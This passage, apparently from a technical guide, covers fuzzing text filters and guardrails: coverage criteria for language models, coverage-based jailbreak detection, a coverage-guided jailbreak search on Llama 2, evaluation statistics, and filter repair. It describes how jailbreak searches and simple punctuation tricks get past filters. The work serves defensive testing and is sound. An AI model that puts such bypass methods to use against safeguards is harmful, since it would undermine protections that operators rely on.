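Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient-based methods in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). Ren and colleagues list this study and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) among the work critical of coverage. Criticisms in this work include a weak correlation between some coverage measures and model quality.

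On image models, the choice of coverage measure also seems to matter little. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) ran 84 fuzzing set-ups, combining seven coverage measures, three rules for choosing seeds and four image collections. Retraining the networks on the errors found helped by similar amounts whichever measure guided the search. But the average running time ranged from about two hours to more than two days, and k-multisection coverage was the slowest.

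The rule for choosing seeds made a clear difference. With a rule that spreads mutations evenly, 78% of the seeds led to at least one error, compared with 7% under TensorFuzz's rule, which prefers recent additions. All 84 set-ups used some coverage measure, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors a search without coverage would find. Seven quite different measures gave much the same result, so the mutations may account for most of the errors.

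### A control with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested the claim on text transformers, using four classification tasks: assigning news stories to topics, judging whether reviews are positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks is filtering, but many filters use the same kinds of network. The detailed results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million), and Llama 2 (7 billion). BERT encodes a whole text at once, Llama 2 predicts text token by token, and T5 combines the two designs.

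Ren and colleagues chose seven measures that they could compute at this size. Four measure neurons individually: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage. Two are versions of NLC, and the last is causal coverage, the share of links between neurons that a statistical test can recover from the activations. Varying the thresholds and numbers of sections gave 11 settings. The researchers averaged each neuron's activations over all tokens in a text, so altering one word in a long message probably changes the average little.

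Earlier studies had added adversarial examples to a test set and reported that coverage rose. But any new text can raise coverage, so Ren and colleagues built three sets of 5,000 texts:

- ordinary texts that the model classified correctly
- noise, meaning the same texts with small changes that left the model's answer as it was
- errors, meaning the same texts with similar changes that made the model's answer wrong

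For example, replacing "How" with "Htow" in a question didn't affect the answer, so the altered question counts as noise. Replacing "medicine" with "medicwne" changed the answer, so it counts as an error.

At the loosest setting, a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage on BERT could not rise at all, because the ordinary texts already brought it to 1.000. Boundary coverage on BERT looked far more promising. Adding errors raised it from 0.496 to between 0.657 and 0.704, depending on the attack tool that produced them. Noise, however, raised boundary coverage almost as much in all three designs:

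| Rise in coverage after adding noise / errors | Decoder (such as Llama 2) | Encoder (such as BERT) | Encoder-decoder (such as T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
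| Boundary coverage | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
| Causal coverage | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Ren and colleagues give two figures for the average extra coverage from errors, 0.32% and 0.28%. The published increases for all settings average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny. Summed over all settings, noise raised coverage 95% as much as errors did.

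Errors raised neuron coverage more than noise did, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 cases. It was largest for decoder models at a threshold of 0.75, where errors raised coverage more than twice as much as noise. The plain version of NLC fell no matter which set was added, which fits Kim and colleagues' objection that more tests can lower it.

A fuzzer that uses boundary coverage to decide which texts to store would therefore be about as likely to keep a harmless misspelling as a text that changes the verdict.

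### Recognising a varied test set

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues kept a random tenth of the ordinary texts and restored the set to its original size with slightly altered copies. They also made a larger set of copies from the same tenth. If coverage reflects variety, it should be highest for the original texts, lower for the larger set of copies and lowest for the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 cases on the classification tasks. For BERT at a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 0.830, 0.746 and 0.657 respectively. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or settings already close to their maximum.

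Another test compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split between two classes. Coverage increased from each set to the next in 30 of 33 cases.

The first test relies on the assumption that a more varied set should have higher coverage, which Kim and colleagues dispute. The results therefore show that coverage usually agrees with one plausible notion of variety, but not that it measures test quality.

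Wei and colleagues got a less favourable result with sets of 100 harmful requests to chatbots. When they increased the number of harm categories in a set from two to ten, the average of five neuron-based measures rose by only 1%, while the average of the measures in RACC, their method based on a few directions inside the model, rose by 52%. The results may disagree because their sets were much smaller than those of Ren and colleagues and varied in subject rather than in the correct label.

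A tester could still use coverage to check a seed corpus. If coverage isn't already near its maximum and 1,000 additional messages hardly raise it, many of those messages probably resemble ones already in the corpus.

### Using coverage to steer the search

The control with noise is stricter than a fuzzer requires. AFL also keeps inputs that don't crash the program and mutates them. A harmless misspelling that pushes a neuron beyond its usual range could also be a good input to mutate, but only running a search can test this.

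Ren and colleagues ran such a search on classifiers, generating 10,000 mutants from 1,000 texts with synonyms, tense changes and repetition. The guided versions stored harmless mutants that raised coverage, then mutated them again.

| Rule for storing mutants | Errors among 10,000 mutants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
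| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| A rise in any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined rule raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, or by 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match these figures. The combined rule found 29% more errors with the same number of mutants, which is a useful gain if it came from coverage.

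It is doubtful that neuron coverage leads to more errors found, because the random search mutated only the 1,000 original texts, while a guided mutant could carry several rounds of changes. Several changes are more likely than one to flip a label, but they are also more likely to alter the meaning, in which case the new label may be correct. TensorFuzz's comparison with random search left the same question open.

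The procedure as printed also measures coverage for a whole batch of mutants. If the batch raises coverage, the search stores every harmless mutant in it, including those that added no coverage.

The combined rule found 230 more errors than boundary coverage, which is hard to explain by coverage. Strong neuron activation coverage is the upper side of boundary coverage, so any mutant that raises it also raises boundary coverage, and adding it to the rule should change nothing. Any gain from coverage should therefore come from neuron coverage, which found only 15 more errors than random mutation when used alone. Chance may account for part of the difference, since Ren and colleagues give one count per rule and no spread between runs.

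A tester with a fixed amount of computing time might also find more errors by ignoring coverage. If the times in the table are for whole runs, the combined rule found about 8 errors a second and neuron coverage alone found about 16. Random mutation skips the coverage calculation, so it should have found at least 16 a second.

### Telling inputs apart

Results are more favourable when the task is to recognise attacks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, studied four open language models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 everyday questions and measured how much 500 more prompts raised neuron coverage in the models' attention layers. Rewordings of the everyday questions raised it by 3.2% on average, while jailbreak prompts, which aim to get past a chatbot's refusals, raised it by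 15.2%.

Zhou and colleagues then turned this difference into a detector. It counts the active neurons in the attention layer of each block of the model, which gives 12 numbers for the smallest model. A small network, trained on 2,500 everyday questions and 2,500 attacks, uses these counts to classify the prompt. Its average accuracy was 93.61% across three models and six collections of prompts, including kinds of attack absent from its training data. It raised many false alarms in some tests, such as one in which it labelled 18% of the ordinary questions from a collection not used in training as attacks.

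The results probably differ from those of Ren and colleagues because of the texts used. Ren and colleagues' noise and errors were small edits of the same texts. The everyday questions and the attacks in the other study came from different collections, and many of the attacks wrapped a request in an elaborate template. Two of the four models had no safety training, and so no trained refusals to get past, but attacks raised their coverage too, by 24% in one case. Zhou and colleagues suggest the unusual templates as a possible reason.

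Wei and colleagues found that neuron-based measures can rank prompts in the wrong order. They took two collections of harmful requests and added either harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks:

| Prompts added | Average rise in neuron-based measures | Average rise in RACC's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, first collection | 21.56% | 0.76% |
| Successful jailbreaks, first collection | 9.60% | 7.67% |
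| Harmless prompts, second collection | 43.26% | 2.68% |
| Successful jailbreaks, second collection | 12.89% | 17.89% |

They also used the measures to sort a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or merely reworded. In the half selected first, 70.0% of the prompts were useful with RACC and 25.3% with the neuron-based measures on the first collection, and 67.1% and 37.6% on the second. A random order would give about 50%, so the neuron-based measures did worse than chance. In a pool where 70% of the attacks had failed, the neuron-based measures picked out successful attacks slightly better than a random order should, and RACC did better still.

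The detector and the rankings work on prompts that already exist. Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of known attacks to train the detector. A search has to choose among texts that do not yet cause errors, so it needs a way to tell which is closest to causing one.

The toy filter with two listed words blocks "winner prize prize" with a score of 6. Adding an exclamation mark to the first word lowers the score to 4, and adding another to the second word lowers it to 2, so the filter passes "winner! prize! prize". A perfect detector of misses would give 1 to this last text and 0 to the other two, although the second is halfway to passing. The detector therefore couldn't guide the search until the search had already found a miss.

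AFL's edge coverage, by contrast, doesn't distinguish a crashing input from a harmless one that takes the same edges, but it lets the fuzzer build on partial progress by keeping inputs that reach new edges.

A detector is therefore more useful as part of the oracle. It could pick the texts a person should read first from those a filter has passed. Ranking texts by coverage saves little else with a classifier, because the same run through the network that measures coverage also produces the verdict. With a chatbot, the ranking can save the time needed to generate and judge long answers.

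Zhou and colleagues also tried using coverage to guide a search for jailbreaks, in a small experiment on Llama 2. They started from five jailbreak prompts, and in each of five rounds GPT-4 wrote ten new versions of each current prompt. One method continued from the version that raised coverage most, and the other from a randomly chosen version. By the fifth round, the guided method had 32 successes and the random one had 12.

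This comparison is fairer than the one by Ren and colleagues, because both methods built on earlier rewrites and used the same number of queries. However, the guided method already led 6 to 2 in the first round, before the choice of parent could have mattered. With only five starting prompts, such a lead can grow without any help from coverage, since rewrites of a successful prompt are likely to succeed too.

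### A comparison that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would run several searches with the same seeds, the same mutations and the same number of queries to the filter. They would differ only in which mutants they store as new parents:

| Search | Mutants it stores | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | none | what the mutations find without any feedback |
| Random storage | as many as the coverage search stores, chosen at random | the effect of building up changes |
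| Coverage | those that raise neuron coverage | the effect of coverage, when compared with random storage |
| Score | those whose score moves towards the wrong verdict | whether coverage beats information that the filter already gives |

Because coverage takes time to compute, a second comparison should give every search the same amount of time instead of the same number of queries. The tester should also repeat each search with many random seeds.

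The experiment should test filters that operators use, such as a spam filter and a toxicity filter, with their normalisers and thresholds. A normaliser may undo many character changes before the text reaches the network, which could remove some of the errors found in experiments on bare classifiers. The experiment should count misses and false alarms separately, starting from blocked texts to find misses and from passed texts to find false alarms. Otherwise a search that drifts towards one verdict could look better than it is.

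People, or a model judge that has been tested, should check a sample of the errors from each search without knowing which search produced them. This matters most for searches that store mutants, because their texts drift further from the seeds.

The main result should be the share of seeds that led to at least one confirmed error, much as Vekariya and colleagues measured it, because a search that stores its finds can produce hundreds of near-copies of one mistake. If the coverage-guided search produced more wrong verdicts than a search that stored inputs at random, but from no more seeds, it would mostly be finding the same weaknesses again.

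## What a fuzzing campaign shows and how its finds are used

A fuzzer chooses parents and mutations at random, so two runs with the same settings can give very different results. When Bhatt and colleagues ran one version of their search against a language-model agent, one random seed produced 16 alerts and another produced none. A tester who saw only one of these runs could have greatly overrated or underrated the method.

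### Repeated runs

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues advised anyone comparing fuzzers to run each one many times (they used 30 runs), for 24 hours per run, on programs with known bugs and from documented seeds. They also called for a sensible baseline and a statistical test.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked whether researchers follow this advice. They studied 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers they found at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023:

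| Shortcoming | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty, such as an interval | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| No comparison with a relevant rival or with the fuzzer the new tool extends | 23% |
| Unequal computing resources | 5% |
| Different seeds for different fuzzers | 5% |

The last two figures are minimums, because many papers don't describe their resources or seeds clearly enough to tell.

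A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose one fuzzer scores about 1,000 in each of three runs and another scores about 1,200 in each of three. The Mann-Whitney U test, the one fuzzing papers use most, uses only the ranking of the runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these one group ranks entirely ahead of the other. Two equally good fuzzers would therefore produce a separation this complete 10% of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5%. With five runs each, they would do so in 2 of 252 cases, or 0.8% of the time.

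Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, along with tests that use the size of the differences as well as their order. One such test, the permutation test, reshuffles the runs between the groups and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per fuzzer are still too few for this test, because the six runs can be divided in only 20 ways.

Comparing many fuzzers also raises the chance of a false positive, a difference that isn't real. If a tester compares all six pairs of four fuzzers and limits the false-positive rate to 5% for each pair, the chance of at least one false positive is as much as 26%. The remedy is to test first whether the four differ at all, and to compare pairs only if that test finds a difference.

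The searches also need equal budgets. Among the papers with unequal resources, one gave every fuzzer the same number of runs instead of the same time, which favours slow fuzzers. Four others gave the new tool preparation time that the other tools didn't get. When the tester rents the filter, queries are usually the scarce resource, so each search should get the same number. When the filter runs on the tester's own machine, equal time is fairer, and it should include computing coverage or preparing a generator.

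### Counting faults instead of failing inputs

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers. They picked papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so the eight aren't a fair sample of the field. They could not fully confirm the claims. Some of the results were:

| Tool | Claim or apparent advantage | What the new experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | more "unique crashes" than AFL | three actual bugs, compared with four for AFL |
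| DARWIN | evolving the choice of mutations improves coverage | no significant difference from changing the choice at random |
| FuzzJIT | 16% to 33% more coverage than its rival Fuzzilli | 2% to 12% less coverage |
| EcoFuzz | more paths found than its rivals | less code covered in nearly every comparison |
| FishFuzz | 8.4% more edges than AFL++ on one program | 1.7% more when both used standard instrumentation |

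MemLock's result matters most for filters, because AFL's count of unique crashes can include the same bug many times. Counts of public vulnerability numbers (CVEs) are inflated in the same way. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in fuzzing papers and found that developers had fixed or at least acknowledged only 43%. They had ignored another 20%, while 11% were invalid and 26% were still unpublished. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to a single bug.

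One gap in a filter can let through any number of texts. If the filter doesn't strip punctuation, a fuzzer can report thousands of misses with exclamation marks, all from that one cause. The number of misses then mostly reflects how long the fuzzer kept mutating the first one it found. The number of separate causes is a better measure, but someone has to sort the misses by cause to get it.

### Estimating what a run has not found

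The number of faults found doesn't show how many remain. A method for estimating this comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, whose wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher serves as the main example in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. For a fuzzer, the Good-Turing estimate is:

```
chance that the next input shows something new
    = behaviours seen exactly once / inputs so far
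```

Suppose a run of 1,000,000 mutants has exposed 45 kinds of fault, 20 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next mutant exposes a new kind is 20 in 1,000,000, or about one new kind per 50,000 further mutants. This is because any mutant in the run, had it come last, would have exposed a new kind only if no other mutant had exposed the same one. That is true of exactly 20 mutants.

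Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the estimate to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

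The estimate shows that discovery had become about nine times slower, although the time since the last new path, which AFL displays, would suggest that it had sped up.

A related formula from ecology estimates the total number of paths the fuzzer could reach. The estimate is the number of paths found so far plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen exactly twice, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had dropped to 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one, but it correctly indicated that the run was still far from complete.

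For a filter, the choice of behaviour to count matters more than the formula. After a few thousand mutants of suitable seeds, the toy prize-scam filter will have taken each of its seven edges many times, so the estimate for new edges is zero even though the filter still passes "winner! prize!". The tester should count kinds of fault instead. The estimate then depends on how the tester sorts the faults, since splitting one cause into several kinds makes it too high and grouping different causes together makes it too low.

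### When the estimate goes wrong

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution. A blind fuzzer with a fixed seed corpus comes close to meeting this assumption, but a coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't, because every input it stores changes which mutants are likely to come next. In the toy filter example, once "prize winner" enters the corpus, blocked texts and their near misses become far more common.

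Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in coverage-guided runs. An engineer who relied on these estimators might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

The estimate can also be far too high if one input shows several new behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a long, rarely used branch. When the 100th input enters this branch for the first time, the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that execute at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

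On eight programs with coverage guidance off, this correction cut the median error to about a fifth of its earlier size. The results were much worse with guidance on. The corrected method's estimates were still typically about 30 times too high, and those of an older method that restarts its count after each discovery were typically more than 2,000 times too low. Overestimates waste computing time, but the older method's underestimates give false confidence.

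A tester can avoid much of this trouble by estimating in a separate run. After the guided search, they freeze the corpus so that the fuzzer stores nothing new, switch off the deterministic stages, and generate a large batch of random mutants. The odds of triggering each fault then stay the same throughout the batch. The estimate applies only to mutants of that corpus. If no fault appeared exactly once, it's safer to enter one than zero for that count, as Lee and Böhme do.

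Another check is possible because many estimators work with blocks of time instead of single inputs. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose dividing the same run into blocks of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and comparing the resulting estimates. If they disagree, the tester shouldn't rely on either.

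### Why an adversary is different

Even a correct estimate applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its seeds with its mutations, a limit that Böhme points out for his own statistical claims. If these mutations change only characters, the campaign provides no evidence about paraphrases. A fuzzer could try a billion inputs without finding a new fault, and a scammer could still get past the filter by writing "you have been chosen to receive a gift".

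A low rate also matters less to an adversary than to a tester. At 500 runs a second, a fault that appears once in 50,000 mutants takes 100 seconds to find. A spammer who finds it can stop generating mutants and send the successful text to everyone on a mailing list. The Good-Turing estimate therefore helps a tester decide when to stop a run or change its mutations, but it doesn't measure the share of malicious messages that will get through.

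Running a second fuzzer with different mutations gives a rough idea of how much the estimate leaves out. If a run with paraphrases finds ten kinds of fault and a long run with character changes found only two of them, the character run was far from a complete test, even if its estimate was very low.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, uses mathematical logic to study the limits of filters. According to NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, the article shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the filters and rules that keep a chatbot from producing forbidden content.

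The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then go through all prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first statement that the checker confirms, and output x. That program takes little more space than the number n written out, so it is much shorter than n, which contradicts the confirmed statement. The checker therefore can't verify any such statement once n is large enough, although some are true. Vassilev gives one theorem for prompts of unlimited length and another for prompts that fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

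This result is narrower than the summary suggests. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without proving any such statement. The theorem sets no limit on false alarms, so it doesn't rule out a filter that stops every malicious prompt by blocking all text. It therefore doesn't establish on its own that some malicious prompt gets past every filter. For prompts of limited length, a table with the correct verdict for each one could exist in principle, though nobody could build it.

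Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. People can phrase the same request in countless ways, and a context window can hold far too many different texts to test them all. Fuzzing results are consistent with this. Vassilev also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a successful prompt, and that new rules make their work harder. NIST therefore recommends a constant search for new prompts, continuous updates, and plans for limiting damage and recovering quickly. The aim is to make finding a new bypass take more resources than attackers have.

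### From a find to a repair

Suppose the toy filter blocks "Winner claim your prize today" and the fuzzer reports that "Winner! claim yuor prize! today" passes. After confirming that the text is still a scam, the tester finds out which of the three changes caused the miss by undoing them one at a time:

1. Without the exclamation mark after "Winner", the score is 2 and the text still passes, so the tester leaves this change undone.
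2. With "yuor" corrected, the text still passes, so the tester leaves this undone too.
3. Without the exclamation mark after "prize", the filter blocks the text, so the tester restores the mark.

The result is "Winner claim your prize! today", which differs from the seed by one character. Reducing in the opposite order would have left the mark after "Winner". Both versions belong in one group, which the tester could call "punctuation attached to a listed word". This kind of reduction shrinks the difference from the seed but keeps the whole message, so a person can still judge whether it's a scam.

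A tester can check the grouping by fixing the suspected cause and rerunning all the finds. Those that the filter now blocks probably shared that cause. Schloegel and colleagues used a developer's patch in a similar way, together with manual inspection, to work out how many bugs caused the crashes MemLock found.

The tester could repair the toy filter by adding "winner!" and "prize!" to its list, or by stripping punctuation from the ends of every word before the lookup. These are the verdicts for six texts:

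| Text | Old filter | Longer list | Stripped punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner! claim prize! (used for the repair) | pass | block | block |
| prize! for lucky winner! (same family) | pass | block | block |
| winner? claim prize? (another family) | pass | pass | block |
| winer claim prise (another family) | pass | pass | pass |
| Our winner! Anna's prize is a book. (harmless) | pass | block | block |
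| Who is the winner? The prize, a book, goes to Anna. (harmless) | pass | pass | block |

Both repairs look perfect in the first two rows. If the tester sets aside a random fifth of the finds to check the repair, that fifth will mostly contain near-copies of the texts used to make it. Only a test on whole families left out of the repair shows that the longer list covers only the exclamation mark.

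The last two rows show that stripping punctuation closes more gaps but also blocks more legitimate messages. The old filter let these two harmless messages through only because of their punctuation. After every repair, the tester therefore has to measure false alarms again, on recent messages that nobody used to design the repair.

Measuring how often a filter blocks legitimate messages takes a large sample. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 legitimate messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. For a service with a million legitimate messages a day, that would be 3,000 false alarms a day.

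### What studies of repair measured

The same problem affects classifiers that operators retrain on a fuzzer's finds. The low error rates that the MTTM study reports after retraining cover only the kinds of alteration its tool produces. Pinneri and Louizos also tested their retrained guard models on unfamiliar writing styles, and two of the models raised more false alarms.

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (Isidoro Román, 2026) shows how much worse a classifier can do on unfamiliar kinds of attack, although the system classifies network traffic, not text. Román trained the classifier on three days of a public collection of attacks and normal traffic. On held-back data of the same kind, it caught 98.2% of the attacks, and 99.5% of its alarms were correct. On a fourth day, which contained kinds of attack absent from the other three, no threshold let it catch 95% of the attacks while keeping 99% of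 its alarms correct.

Firewall rules are also hard to repair by hand. Li and colleagues describe tuning them as complex, labour-intensive and costly, because a firewall has to stop new attacks without blocking legitimate messages. Appelt and colleagues, who built the ML-Driven attack search, also worked on automating the repair. Their method takes attacks that got past the firewall and a set of legitimate requests, then searches for regular expressions that block as many of the attacks and as few of the requests as possible.

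Often no single rule is best for both goals. Of the two repairs to the toy filter, stripping punctuation stops more scams and the longer list blocks fewer harmless messages. An automatic search can offer several such compromises, and the operator has to choose between them. The search can also overfit, because a regular expression may match every known attack through some accidental feature they share. Automatically generated rules therefore need testing on held-out families as much as a retrained classifier does.

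### Fuzzing with every release

Later changes can undo a repair. To catch this, the tester keeps a regression corpus of every confirmed find, with its original seed, family and correct verdict, and reruns it on each new version. The corpus should also include harmless messages that the filter once blocked. The tester shouldn't minimise the corpus by coverage, because that would discard most of the finds.

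Old attacks can get through again when operators remove rules. Isidoro Román replayed botnet traffic from 2011 through the network monitor Suricata with 50,010 current rules loaded, and it raised no alerts. He attributes this to the rule set's maintainers retiring rules for old threats as they add new ones. Removing old rules can be reasonable, since each takes time to run and may cause false alarms, but testing against a regression corpus makes it a deliberate decision.

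A corpus of old finds can't reveal new ones, and a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the filter's miss rate is low, because the tester has already repaired the filter against those texts. Finding new faults requires further fuzzing, which Google's OSS-Fuzz does continuously for more than 1,200 open-source projects. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends running adversarial tests on AI products automatically after every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration. The tests she describes are predefined, so they resemble a regression corpus more than a fuzzer.

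A release pipeline for a text filter can combine the two:

| When | What the pipeline runs | What holds up the release |
|---|---|---|
| After every change to the rules or model | the regression corpus and a fixed set of legitimate messages | an old miss that passes again, or too many false alarms |
| Every night | a fuzzer that starts from the stored corpus and compares the new version with the released one | a new kind of fault that a person considers serious |
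| Before a major release | repeated runs with held-out families and fresh legitimate messages | a clear rise in misses or false alarms |

A fuzzer will nearly always find some text that a filter misjudges, so a pipeline that stopped at every find would almost never release anything. The regression test for a retrained classifier also needs to allow some failures, because a new version often gets a few old finds wrong while improving on most. The operator can limit the failures allowed in each family, so that a good average can't hide the failure of a whole family that had been repaired.

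Continuous fuzzing also requires deciding how to divide computing time. In 2018, when OSS-Fuzz covered about 50 projects and generated some 10 trillion inputs a day, Böhme criticised it for giving every project roughly the same time, although some stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days. An operator who fuzzes a filter in five languages could run a short unguided batch for each and give the next night's time to the language with the highest Good-Turing estimate.
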